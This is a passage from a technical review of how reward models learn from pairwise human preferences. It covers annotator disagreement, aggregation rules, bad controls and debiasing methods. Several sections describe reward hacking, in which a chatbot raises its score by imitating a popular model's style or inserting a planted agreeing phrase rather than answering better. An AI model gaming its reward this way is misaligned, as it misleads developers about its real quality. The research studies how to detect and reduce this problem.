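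A method for recovering average utility therefore needs extra assumptions or extra data. *The Sign Estimator* relies on assumptions and replaces the usual loss with one that depends only on whether the model picks the winner. In simulations, this lowered disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But its assumptions must exclude either the grant example or the case where everyone agrees on −0.08, because both produce identical votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call satisfying users on average a minimal requirement and say it is unclear whether standard training meets it.

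### The other responses in the dataset

An election has a fixed list of candidates, but developers decide which language models write the responses in a preference dataset. The Borda count averages over whatever responses they include, so a different mix can produce a different ranking. Shirali and colleagues show this with two equally common types of user:

| Response | Value to type A | Value to type B | Average |
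|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 beats response 1 with 50.2% of the votes. But response 1 beats response 3 57% of the time, while response 2 beats response 3 only 52% of the time. If response 3 makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset and the other two are equally common, the trained reward model ranks response 2 first. If response 3 makes up 4%, the model ranks response 1 first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

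*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains this sensitivity. Bradley-Terry training minimises the mismatch between actual and predicted vote shares, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces every share exactly, the weights make no difference. When people disagree, usually no set of scores can do this, and training improves the fit on common pairs by worsening it on rare ones.

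Shirali and colleagues tested how often the mix could matter for real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as responses and estimated their values to groups of participants. A different mix of options could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. Shifting 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change the ranking for half of the 306. It's hard to say whether rankings of chatbot responses would be more or less stable than rankings of a handful of survey options.

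The Borda count can also favour compromises. In another of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so they rank first, even though their average value is 1 and the other two each average 1.33.

### Reasons to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain from lying in a Borda election. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. Suppose five annotators compare three answers to a health question: a brief one, a detailed one and a refusal. All five rank the refusal last. Three prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, and the other two prefer the detailed answer. If everyone labels every pair honestly, the brief answer has 8 wins, the detailed one has 7 and the refusal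 has none.

Now suppose the two people who like detail falsely claim to prefer the refusal to the brief answer. The brief answer drops to 6 wins, so the detailed answer, still with 7, comes first. These two people got the ranking they wanted by lying about a pair that didn't include their favourite.

None of these papers shows that annotators actually do this. One annotator among thousands has little influence and would need some idea of how the others vote. A coordinated group on a public voting site would have a better chance.

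Asking people how strongly they prefer a response would not remove the incentive to misreport. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to online ratings, where some users give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. They propose a remedy from auction theory, in which annotators report a probability for each answer and bear a cost that makes honesty their best strategy. This works if annotators weigh that cost against how far the pooled opinion is from their own, as Park and colleagues assume. To use this remedy, a company would have to tie annotators' pay to their answers.

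### Predicting a distribution of scores

A developer who has no record of the hidden context can still look for signs of it. In distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues developed for this purpose, the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is then

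$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The categorical version instead divides the probability among ten fixed scores, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate. In both versions the spread stands for the effect of hidden context, and more data would not make it disappear.

The $r^2$ diagnostic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves:

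$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

If the means have a variance of 3 across responses and the average variance around each mean is 1, $r^2$ is 0.75 and hidden context accounts for the remaining quarter of the variance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged half of its pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, so the criterion is hidden context for a single model trained on both halves. In the original data, a model could guess the criterion from the type of request, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators 63% of the time when it used the same criterion as they did. The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels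 alone and 0.53 on the mixture.

The categorical model showed the same pattern, with $r^2$ values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Its value for harmlessness alone equals the other model's value for the mixture, so a single $r^2$ means little without a comparison from the same type of model. DPL also treats careless choices as hidden context, so a low $r^2$ can come from poor labelling as well as conflicting aims.

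A developer can use the spread to make the reward model more cautious by ranking each response by a low score, the one at the 1% point of its distribution. In a further test, the researchers collected 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful response and measured how often each model scored the harmful one higher.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
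|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious scoring, the categorical model did worse than the standard one, so the improvement comes from penalising responses with a wide spread. If the dataset records which criterion each annotator used, the developer can instead train two models and choose how to combine them.

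Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that DPL predicts a separate distribution for each item, so it does not record which people like which responses. Suppose two responses each please half of the users. DPL's predictions don't show whether it is the same half. This makes no difference if the system gives only one response, but if it gives one and then the other, it may please each half once or the same half twice.

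### Information that anonymous choices lack

Some of the missing information is easy to collect. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that an even split of anonymous votes can come from random choices, from firm disagreement, or from a form that required an answer when nobody had a preference.

A "no preference" option reveals the last case. Repeated labels from the same annotators separate the other two, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that

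$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different annotators disagree, $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator gives two different answers, and $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement between people. If annotators choose at random, both rates are one half and $\tau$ is 0. If they are firmly split, the same annotator never changes sides, so $\tau$ is 1.

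The formula treats a person's two answers as independent given their underlying preference. If people remember their first answer and stick to it, random choices will look like lasting disagreement. The tests used only simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for each pair plus some repeats. MultiPref has only four labels per pair, so in practice a developer would have to pool information from many pairs.

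Another option is to have annotators choose from more than two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that one binary choice per person can't reveal the distribution of tastes, even with infinitely many people. In its counterexample, two groups of equal size have exactly opposite tastes. If half of the annotators like tables and half dislike them equally strongly, the vote on every pair splits evenly, whether those tastes are mild or extreme.

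A choice among three responses can reveal the difference. Suppose the responses contain no table, one table and two tables, and each table adds $\beta$ to a response's value for one half of the annotators and subtracts $\beta$ for the other half. Nobody likes the middle response best, but people with mild tastes still pick it fairly often. Its share is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 24% when $\beta$ is 1 and 5% when $\beta$ is 3. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a result from econometrics to show that three-way choices identify the whole distribution of tastes, including its average. The result requires enough variety among the responses, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The second condition is a strong one, since reward models normally learn their features from the data. Annotators would also have to read three answers instead of two.

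Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add judgments of single responses to the mean-and-variance model. That model predicts the same choices if a developer doubles every mean and every standard deviation. To fix the scale, they give each response two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, for whether its quality reaches a lower and a higher threshold. The shares of people who answer yes provide two equations for the response's mean and standard deviation. For example, with thresholds at 0 and 1, if 84% of people place a response above the lower one and 50% above the higher one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 3.9, so this response is much more divisive.

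These calculations work only if scores follow a normal distribution. In the grant example, the 20% of customers with low incomes would place the grant response above both thresholds and everyone else would place it below both, so the two shares are equal and the equations have no solution. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the anchors came from other reward models and AI judges. Training on MultiPref with these anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Much of the gain may simply come from information supplied by the stronger models that provided the anchors. On a second benchmark, one of the anchored models scored slightly lower than the standard model, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%.

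Shirali and colleagues show that if a dataset links each comparison to another by the same person, the developer can estimate how much the reward gap varies between people and correct the Bradley-Terry formula for that variance. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the trained policy towards the responses with the highest average reward. But the correction is approximate, and even with the correct variance it would still rank the grant response below the alternative. It accounts for how much the gap varies, but not for a few people gaining a lot while many lose a little.

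If every type of user labels every pair, the developer can recover the average exactly by looking only at unanimous verdicts. Suppose each panel has four high-income students and one low-income student. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous panel favours the grant response are

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u} = e^{4 \times (-0.6) + 4} = e^{1.6} \approx 5$$

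where $\Delta_u$ is the value of the grant information to panel member $u$. The log-odds of 1.6, divided by five members, give the correct average of +0.32.

The drawback is that only 1.9% of panels would be unanimous, so the labels from the rest would be wasted. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types of user, this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that train the language model directly on the labels. They suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses every label but requires more training and storage.

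### Rules for combining known groups

Once each group has its own reward model, the developer can choose how to combine them. Besides the support of Harsanyi's theorem, averaging has a practical advantage. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a rule that combines the groups' rewards separately for each response must be a weighted sum. Otherwise, adding a constant to one group's rewards could change the ranking, even though the votes would stay the same. Weighting each person equally makes this sum the average.

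The main objection to averaging is that a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else. This helps the low-income students in the grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous in other cases. People may also disagree with giving everyone equal weight. Shirali and colleagues, who favour the average, accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

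A max-min rule protects the worst-off group by choosing the response whose lowest reward across groups is highest. This prevents a majority from sacrificing a minority for small gains of its own. But the rule's choice depends on the constant added to each group's rewards, which people's choices don't reveal. If the alternative is worth 0 to both income groups, the grant response is worth −0.6 to high-income students and +4 to low-income students, so the rule rejects it to protect the high-income students. Suppose we add 5 to the high-income students' rewards for both responses because they are better off anyway. Their votes stay the same, but the lowest reward is now 4 with the grant information and 0 without it, so the rule accepts the grant response.

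Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by using regret, which is how much a group loses compared with its own best option. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards does not change its regret. High-income students lose 0.6 if the grant information is included, and low-income students lose 4 if it is left out, so a rule that minimises the largest regret includes it. However, the rule ignores the size of the groups, and would still include the information if only one student in a thousand had a low income. Like averaging, it also needs a common unit for comparing the groups' losses.

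A developer can also put off the decision by keeping several reward models. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues look for a Pareto-optimal set, in which no model can be replaced by one that serves some group better and no group worse. Their method doesn't need group labels. It starts with many candidate models and goes through the comparisons in random order, dropping the candidates that score the rejected option higher, unless that would drop them all. The survivor joins the set. The method repeats this with new random orders and produces new candidates by making small random changes to the survivors.

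In the test with harmful responses, such a set preferred the harmful one 17.6% of the time when the researchers averaged its members' scores, and 15.0% when they used a cautious score. A set of models doesn't require a common unit for different people's preferences, and a developer could later pick a personalised reward model from it for each user. But for a single chatbot, someone still has to choose between the models. In the grant example, the set would contain one model that includes the information and one that leaves it out. The theorem behind the method also assumes that people never choose by mistake, so with real annotators, some models in the set may reflect errors rather than any group's preferences.

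Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the weighting of groups explicit. A model predicts how individual annotators would judge an item, and the developer decides who sits on the jury. A jury of twelve that mirrored the company's customers would usually vote against the grant information, while one with seven low-income students would usually vote for it. Anyone can see from the list of jurors whose views count, and can argue for a different list. However, if each juror has one vote, the verdict doesn't reflect how much the grant matters to each of them. The developer also needs to know enough about the annotators to predict their individual judgments.

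## When adding a variable makes the learned reward worse

Some variables make the learned reward a worse estimate of what the developer wants to know, which is how much a change in the response changes people's preference for it. A developer who worries about hidden context may include these variables by giving the reward model everything in the dataset.

### Good and bad controls

A control is a variable an analyst includes in a model to isolate the effect of another variable. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) point out in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that most textbooks warn about omitting relevant variables without explaining how to tell which ones are relevant. Readers may therefore conclude that more controls are always better. The paper calls a control good if it reduces the bias in an estimate, bad if it increases the bias, and neutral if it does neither.

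To find out which it is, the analyst draws arrows from causes to effects. Let $X$ be a feature of the response, such as jargon, $Y$ the choice, and $Z$ the possible control.

| Pattern | Name | What including $Z$ does |
|---|---|---|
| $X \to Z \to Y$ | Chain | Hides part of the effect of $X$ |
| $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$ | Fork | Removes a misleading association |
| $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$ | Collider | Creates a misleading association |

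Expertise, the confounder in the jargon example, forms a fork and is a good control.

Colliders are less intuitive. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. Smoking probably doesn't protect these babies. If a baby is small and the mother doesn't smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and these causes can be deadlier than smoking. Comparing only small babies creates an association between not smoking and these other causes.

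The analyst needs to block every path between $X$ and $Y$ that is not part of the effect of $X$ on $Y$, without blocking the effect itself. Cinelli and colleagues show that including some variables settled before the treatment does harm, while including some that the treatment could affect is harmless. The common rule of thumb, which is to include the first kind and leave out the second, can therefore be wrong about both.

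### Bad controls in preference data

The examples below about subscriptions, accuracy ratings and model assignment are illustrations with invented numbers. The PRISM example describes how that dataset was collected.

Suppose a company records whether each user has a paid subscription. Half of the users have an employer who pays for one, and these employers' settings send requests to a model that writes a lot of jargon. Half of all users, regardless of where they work, enjoy technical detail, and they all subscribe, even if they have to pay themselves. Nobody else subscribes. A subscription is a common effect of two hidden causes, the employer's settings and the user's enthusiasm for technical detail, and it changes neither the responses nor anyone's taste.

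Enthusiasts choose jargon over plain language 73% of the time, and everyone else does so 27% of the time. People with an employer's subscription choose between the two in 90% of their comparisons, compared with 10% for other people. If the reward model ignores subscriptions, enthusiasts supply half of the comparisons between jargon and plain language, and jargon wins 50% of all such comparisons, which is the correct figure for the population.

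Now the developer adds subscription as an input. Two-thirds of subscribers are enthusiasts, but they supply only 53% of subscribers' comparisons involving jargon, because those who pay for themselves rarely see jargon. Jargon therefore wins 51% of these comparisons, but it would win 58% if all subscribers saw it equally often. Among non-subscribers it wins 27%. Averaging over the three-quarters of users who subscribe and the quarter who don't gives 45%, which is wrong, although the estimate without subscription was correct.

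If subscribing also changed people's preferences, for instance because paying customers expect more thorough answers, leaving it out would cause bias too. Cinelli and colleagues show that determining whether including it or leaving it out is worse would then require further assumptions, such as a limit on how strong the hidden causes are.

A variable on the path from the response to the judgment causes a different problem. Suppose annotators rate the accuracy of each response before choosing between them. A source citation raises the accuracy rating by 2 points, and each point adds 0.5 to the log-odds of being chosen, so the citation adds 1 to the log-odds. A reward model that receives the ratings can attribute this whole effect to them and none to the citation. If the developer then scores new responses with the rating fixed at a typical value, citing a source does not raise the chatbot's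 score.

Including the ratings would make sense if the developer wanted to know whether citations sway people for reasons other than apparent accuracy. Even then, the estimate would be wrong if something unmeasured, such as an annotator's general liking for one response, affected both the ratings and the choices.

Leaving out every variable that the treatment affects isn't safe either. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls" (2026)* examines a method that compares how outcomes change over time in a treated and an untreated group. With this method, including a variable that the treatment could affect is justified only if the treatment did not in fact affect it, and dropping it is justified only if it has no influence on how outcomes would have changed without treatment. A similar problem could arise if a developer measures a user's knowledge of a topic after a conversation, because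 the measurement combines what the user knew beforehand, which is a confounder, with what the responses taught them. Measuring it before the conversation would avoid the problem.

In PRISM, the model used in later turns of a conversation is a consequence of the person's first choice. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* describes how people compare up to four responses from different language models in the first turn, and the model that wrote the winner then writes all the responses in later turns. A reward model given that model's name while learning from the first turn could predict the first choice without learning anything about the responses. The same would happen if a developer included the whole conversation as context and the later model's style was easy to recognise. This shortcut would be unavailable when the finished reward model scores a first response, because no later turn exists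 yet.

Weaker consequences of the choice, such as whether the user said thank you, distort the reward less obviously. Cinelli and colleagues show that including a consequence of the choice generally makes the estimated size of a feature's effect wrong. The one exception is a feature that affects neither the choice nor the consequence, whose estimated effect will still correctly be zero.

Finally, controlling for a variable can amplify an existing bias. In the linear example about ratings, jargon lowered every rating by half a point and experts rated everything 2 points higher. Suppose half of the users are experts, the developer doesn't know which half, and the company randomly assigns each user one of two language models. The technical model uses jargon in 95% of its responses to experts and 75% of its responses to other people. The plain model uses jargon in 25% of its responses to experts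 and 5% of its responses to other people.

Across both models, experts make up 60% of the people who got jargon and 40% of those who didn't. If the developer ignores which model wrote each response, the omitted-variable formula gives an estimated effect of jargon of $-0.5 + 2 \times 0.2 = -0.1$. If the developer controls for the model, the estimate compares responses within each model. Experts make up 56% of the people who got jargon from the technical model but only 17% of those who got plain language from it. The gap is also 39 points for the plain model, so the estimate becomes $-0.5 + 2 \times 0.39 = +0.28$.

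The random assignment created differences in jargon that had nothing to do with expertise. Controlling for the assignment discards these differences, so expertise accounts for a larger share of those that remain. The developer would do better to compare the two models directly. The technical model uses jargon 70 percentage points more often and its average rating is 0.35 lower, so the true effect is $-0.35/0.7 = -0.5$. This works only if the models differ in nothing else that affects the ratings. Controlling for a variable like the assignment is certain to amplify the bias only in linear models, and in others it sometimes reduces the bias.

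### When some comparisons are missing

Even a good control requires data with overlap, meaning that every kind of user or setting appears with every kind of prompt and response. This is unrealistic for text if taken literally, because few people ever see the same prompt and responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore propose a weaker condition, that the data include every combination of the features that matter, such as topic, tone and completeness.

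They tested how much this matters with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, hid both scores from the reward model, and varied the correlation between them in the training pairs. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell more, from 64.5% to 57.8%.

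Only pairs of this second kind show how people trade one quality against the other. If the features follow a bell curve, these pairs make up 50% of the data when the correlation is zero, 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, and accuracy on these pairs had fallen to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6. A developer who tested the model only on data like the training set would hardly notice the drop.

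Overlap is likely to be worse when a context variable affects which prompts people write. In HH-RLHF, annotators judging harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, while those judging helpfulness mostly asked for assistance. A developer might want to know which answer to a dangerous request a person focused on helpfulness would prefer, but the original data contain no such judgments.

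Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets of 30,000 comparisons from Siththaranjan and colleagues' version of the data, which has artificial labels for the opposite objective. They varied $\rho$, the share of comparisons in which the annotator's objective matched the type of prompt. The two always match at $\rho = 1$, as in the original data, and are unrelated at $\rho = 0.5$.

The comparison covered three designs, all of which receive the objective as an input. The base model adds the objective to its other inputs. The multihead model first builds a shared representation of the prompt and response without using the objective, then passes it to one of two output networks, depending on the objective. The shared representation reflects the idea that a response has the same qualities whoever is judging it.

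The adversarial model adds another network, which is trained to predict the objective from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation so that these predictions fail but it still predicts people's choices. This is meant to remove information about the type of prompt, which could otherwise wrongly affect which response the model scores higher.

| $\rho$ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
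|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |

At $\rho = 1$, the training data contained no mismatched examples for any design to learn from. All three models scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, even though they received the objective as an input. The adversarial design, which was expected to help most, did slightly worse than the others. With 20% mismatched examples, the adversarial model reached 61.3%, 4.6 points above the base model and higher than the base model's score with 50%.

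The recovery may be smaller than it looks. GPT-3.5 labeled the mismatched cases and people labeled the matched ones, so a model trained on more mismatched examples also had more chances to learn how GPT-3.5 judges. Having people label the mismatched cases too would show how much of the improvement is due to overlap.

### Randomised prompts and targeted comparisons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changing the model has limited benefit and that developers should change how they collect data. For example, developers could assign prompts at random, which would lower $\rho$ to 0.5.

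The table also shows that accuracy on matched cases fell between $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, by 3.2 points for the base model and about 2 points for the other two. The number of comparisons stayed the same, so each type of matched case had half as many examples. If nearly all of a company's users will write matched prompts, randomising could make its reward model worse for them.

Random assignment also means that people judge requests they didn't write. Someone who reads a stranger's question about medication doesn't know what the stranger already tried or why they asked, so the label may be less informative about what a real user would want. Community Alignment used a compromise: participants usually picked their own topics, but in about 2% of cases they started from a prompt the researchers supplied, so that different people judged the same request.

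Developers can also collect fewer comparisons and choose them more carefully. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest generating pairs of responses that differ in only one feature, concentrating on cases where the model is least certain, and balancing the features across demographic groups. Comparing the same content in a formal and an informal tone, for example, would directly test whether tone matters. This requires language models that can change only the tone of a response, and someone must first have decided that tone was worth testing.

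### Variables that a reward model infers

A variable left out of the inputs can still affect the reward if the model can infer it from the text. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* looked for such variables in PRISM and Community Alignment. The researchers trained 25 reward models on different parts of each dataset, leaving each participant's choices out of the training data for five models. They then compared how well a choice was predicted by models that had trained on it and by models that hadn't. A large gap means that the models trained on the choice had memorised it. To find out what kinds of choices were memorised, they checked which properties of the responses and participants predicted the gap.

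In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models never received the language models' names, so they must have relied on differences in style. They consistently scored some language models' responses higher, mostly those that people also tended to prefer. The reward models' accuracy dropped sharply on unseen comparisons in which a usually popular language model lost. They did better on such comparisons in their training data because they had memorised them.

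All the responses in Community Alignment come from one language model, so there are no differences between language models to learn. The reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them were recruited in a second round aimed at less educated participants. The paper concludes that the models had memorised how the participants were recruited. But education and recruitment round almost coincide in these data, which is itself a lack of overlap, so it is hard to say which one matters.

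The researchers deliberately trained the models for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out choices was highest after one, so the models may have memorised more than a normal reward model would. The models were also small, with one billion parameters, though a three-billion-parameter version gave similar results. The analysis finds associations but can't establish what the models use internally.

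A reward model that recognises popular language models may still do well on test data from the same models, because popularity predicts quality fairly well there. But if a developer uses it to train a new chatbot, the chatbot could earn a higher score by imitating a popular model's style without giving better answers. The paper recommends testing reward models on language models and groups of users that were not in the training data. Developers can also take both responses in a pair from the same language model, as Community Alignment does. The effect of the model's identity then cancels out of the comparison, just as the effect of an annotator's generosity does.

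### Removing a variable's influence

Researchers have also tried to stop a reward model from using a variable even when the text reveals it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from an ideal called counterfactual invariance. A reward is invariant to length, for example, if the score would stay the same when the length changed and nothing else did. Developers rarely have such pairs, because it is hard to produce a version of a 100-word answer that has 50 words and is otherwise identical. The researchers therefore penalise something they can observe, which is a difference between the scores of short and long responses:

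$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, the developer sorts the responses into bins by length, and $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far apart two distributions are. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The unconditional version compares all responses across bins, while the conditional version compares preferred responses only with preferred ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones.

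A chatbot trained on a standard reward model used a planted phrase that agreed with the user in all 50 of its sampled answers for 93% of test questions. The unconditional penalty lowered this share to 63%, and the conditional penalty lowered it to 20%. In a test for demographic discrimination, where lower scores are better, the conditional penalty reduced the average score from 0.121 to 0.084, and the unconditional penalty reduced it to 0.058.

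The results for reviews were less consistent. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review was about one subject, such as food. For restaurant reviews that mentioned prices, the conditional penalty reduced a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. For film reviews that mentioned music, it reduced bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. The unconditional penalty reduced bias only to 9.5 there, but raised accuracy to 88%. The researchers leave this trade-off for later work. The stricter conditional penalty may have removed information the model needed to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

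This could happen with length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that complete answers are rarely short. Suppose a complete answer of any length is worth 1 and an incomplete one 0, and that 80% of long answers are complete but only 20% of short ones. The average long answer is then worth 0.8 and the average short one 0.2. To make scores independent of length, a penalty must at least make these averages equal. If it does so by taking 0.6 off every long answer, a long complete answer scores 0.4 and a short incomplete one 0. The penalty has reduced the difference between these two answers from 1 to 0.4, even though people's preferences never depended on length.

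The theory behind the penalty avoids this problem by assuming that the legitimate qualities of a response are unrelated to the unwanted variable. The assumption fails for length, because completeness is a legitimate quality and makes answers longer. A developer who wants to remove the effect of length first has to decide whether people like long answers for their length or for their content.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder to turn each prompt and response into two sets of numbers before training the reward model. One set may depend on the unwanted variable, and a penalty makes the other independent of it. Together, the sets must contain enough information to reconstruct the original text, which makes the encoder less likely to discard useful information. The reward model receives only the independent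 set.

The researchers trained models on data with a planted bias and tested them as the bias weakened or reversed. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across these tests.

| Reward model | Planted phrase of agreement | Biased shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Separated representation | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

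On the reviews, the standard model did much worse than guessing because the clue it had learned now predicted the wrong answer. The new method avoided this, though 60% accuracy is still poor for a choice between positive and negative. The penalty also helped far less here than in the original experiments, which used a much larger language model, so the size of the gain depends on the setup.

The method still relies on independence, so it can discard completeness along with length. Ng and colleagues also prove that developers who can't name the unwanted variable can remove bias by keeping only the features that influence every annotator. If one annotator cares about features 1 to 4 and another about features 3 to 5, only features 3 and 4 would be kept. The proof assumes that every annotator responds to all the legitimate features and that no illegitimate feature influences every annotator.

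Both assumptions are doubtful for real preferences. If only wheelchair users care whether travel directions mention steps, the method would treat that preference as bias and remove it. It would also keep a bias toward longer responses if every annotator shared it. The paper's experiments cover only the case where the developer names the variable, so they don't show how the other version would behave with real annotators.

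Annotators can also tell the developer which features mattered to them. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a short reason to each choice. A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the method splits the reward model's representation $\phi$ of each option into a part that points in the same direction and a remainder:

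$$\phi = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi + \phi_{\perp}$$

Training requires the first part to explain the choice. In the strict version, the remainder $\phi_{\perp}$ must contribute equally to the reward of both options. In a looser version, the first part only has to account for more of the difference in reward than the remainder does.

The experiments used simulated robots and automatically generated reasons. In one task, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training, and the reason given was that the cube was larger. When the researchers swapped the colours, a model without reasons chose correctly 60% of the time and the strict version 82%. With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, the strict version reached 78%. But when the researchers trained on four tasks together, accuracy at pulling the larger cube was lower with reasons (86%) than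 without (91%).

The strict version works best if the stated reason is the only thing that matters. In a second set of tasks, the robots' movements differed in several relevant ways, and Hwang and colleagues warn that the strict version "may overly penalize legitimate differences" there. When they added misleading background colours to these tasks and then swapped the colours, the looser version scored 79% and 90% on two tasks, while the strict version scored 71% and 76%. Without reasons, the scores were 37% and 23%.

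People who compare chatbot responses often have several reasons for their choice but write down only one. An annotator might write "it's shorter" when the chosen answer was also the only correct one. The strict version would then attribute the whole preference to brevity and train the reward model to ignore the difference in correctness. Some participants in Community Alignment explained their choices in their own words, so researchers could use these data to check how often this happens.

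## Annotator identity: groups, individuals and rating habits

An annotator belongs to demographic groups, has tastes that other members of those groups may not share, and has rating habits such as carelessness or strictness. An annotator's ID number in a dataset stands for all of these at once.

### Where identity enters a choice

Suppose annotator $i$, a member of group $G$, values response $a$ at

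$$u_i(x,a) = r(x,a) + g_G(x,a) + t_i(x,a) + c_i$$

Here $r$ is the population's average value for the response, $g_G$ is the group's departure from that average, and $t_i$ is the annotator's departure from the group. The constant $c_i$ is lower for a strict annotator than for a generous one. The chance that the annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\eta_i + \beta_i\,[\,u_i(x,a)-u_i(x,b)\,]\big)$$

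This adapts Xing's formula by giving each annotator their own $\eta_i$ and multiplier $\beta_i$. Strictness cancels, as generosity did earlier, while group and individual tastes stay in the bracket. Carelessness lowers $\beta_i$, and $\eta_i$ represents a habit of picking the left-hand response.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains where the noise comes from in a model without $\eta_i$. Each annotator adds a random error to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Larger errors mean a smaller $\beta_i$. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a temperature $T$, which is $1/\beta$, and shows that a labeller who is right about a pair 90% of the time at $T=1$ is right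 only 75% of the time at $T=2$. At $\beta = 0$, the labeller is equally likely to pick either response.

One pair of responses isn't enough to tell which part of the formula explains an annotator's choices. An annotator who picks the response with jargon half the time may be careless or may have no preference about jargon. Comparisons that test other qualities, such as accuracy, separate the two, because a careless annotator will also pick the inaccurate answer too often. Some models estimate the noise for groups instead of individuals. *Labels have Human Values* (2026), for example, learns one temperature for each group of people with similar values.

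### What group labels explain

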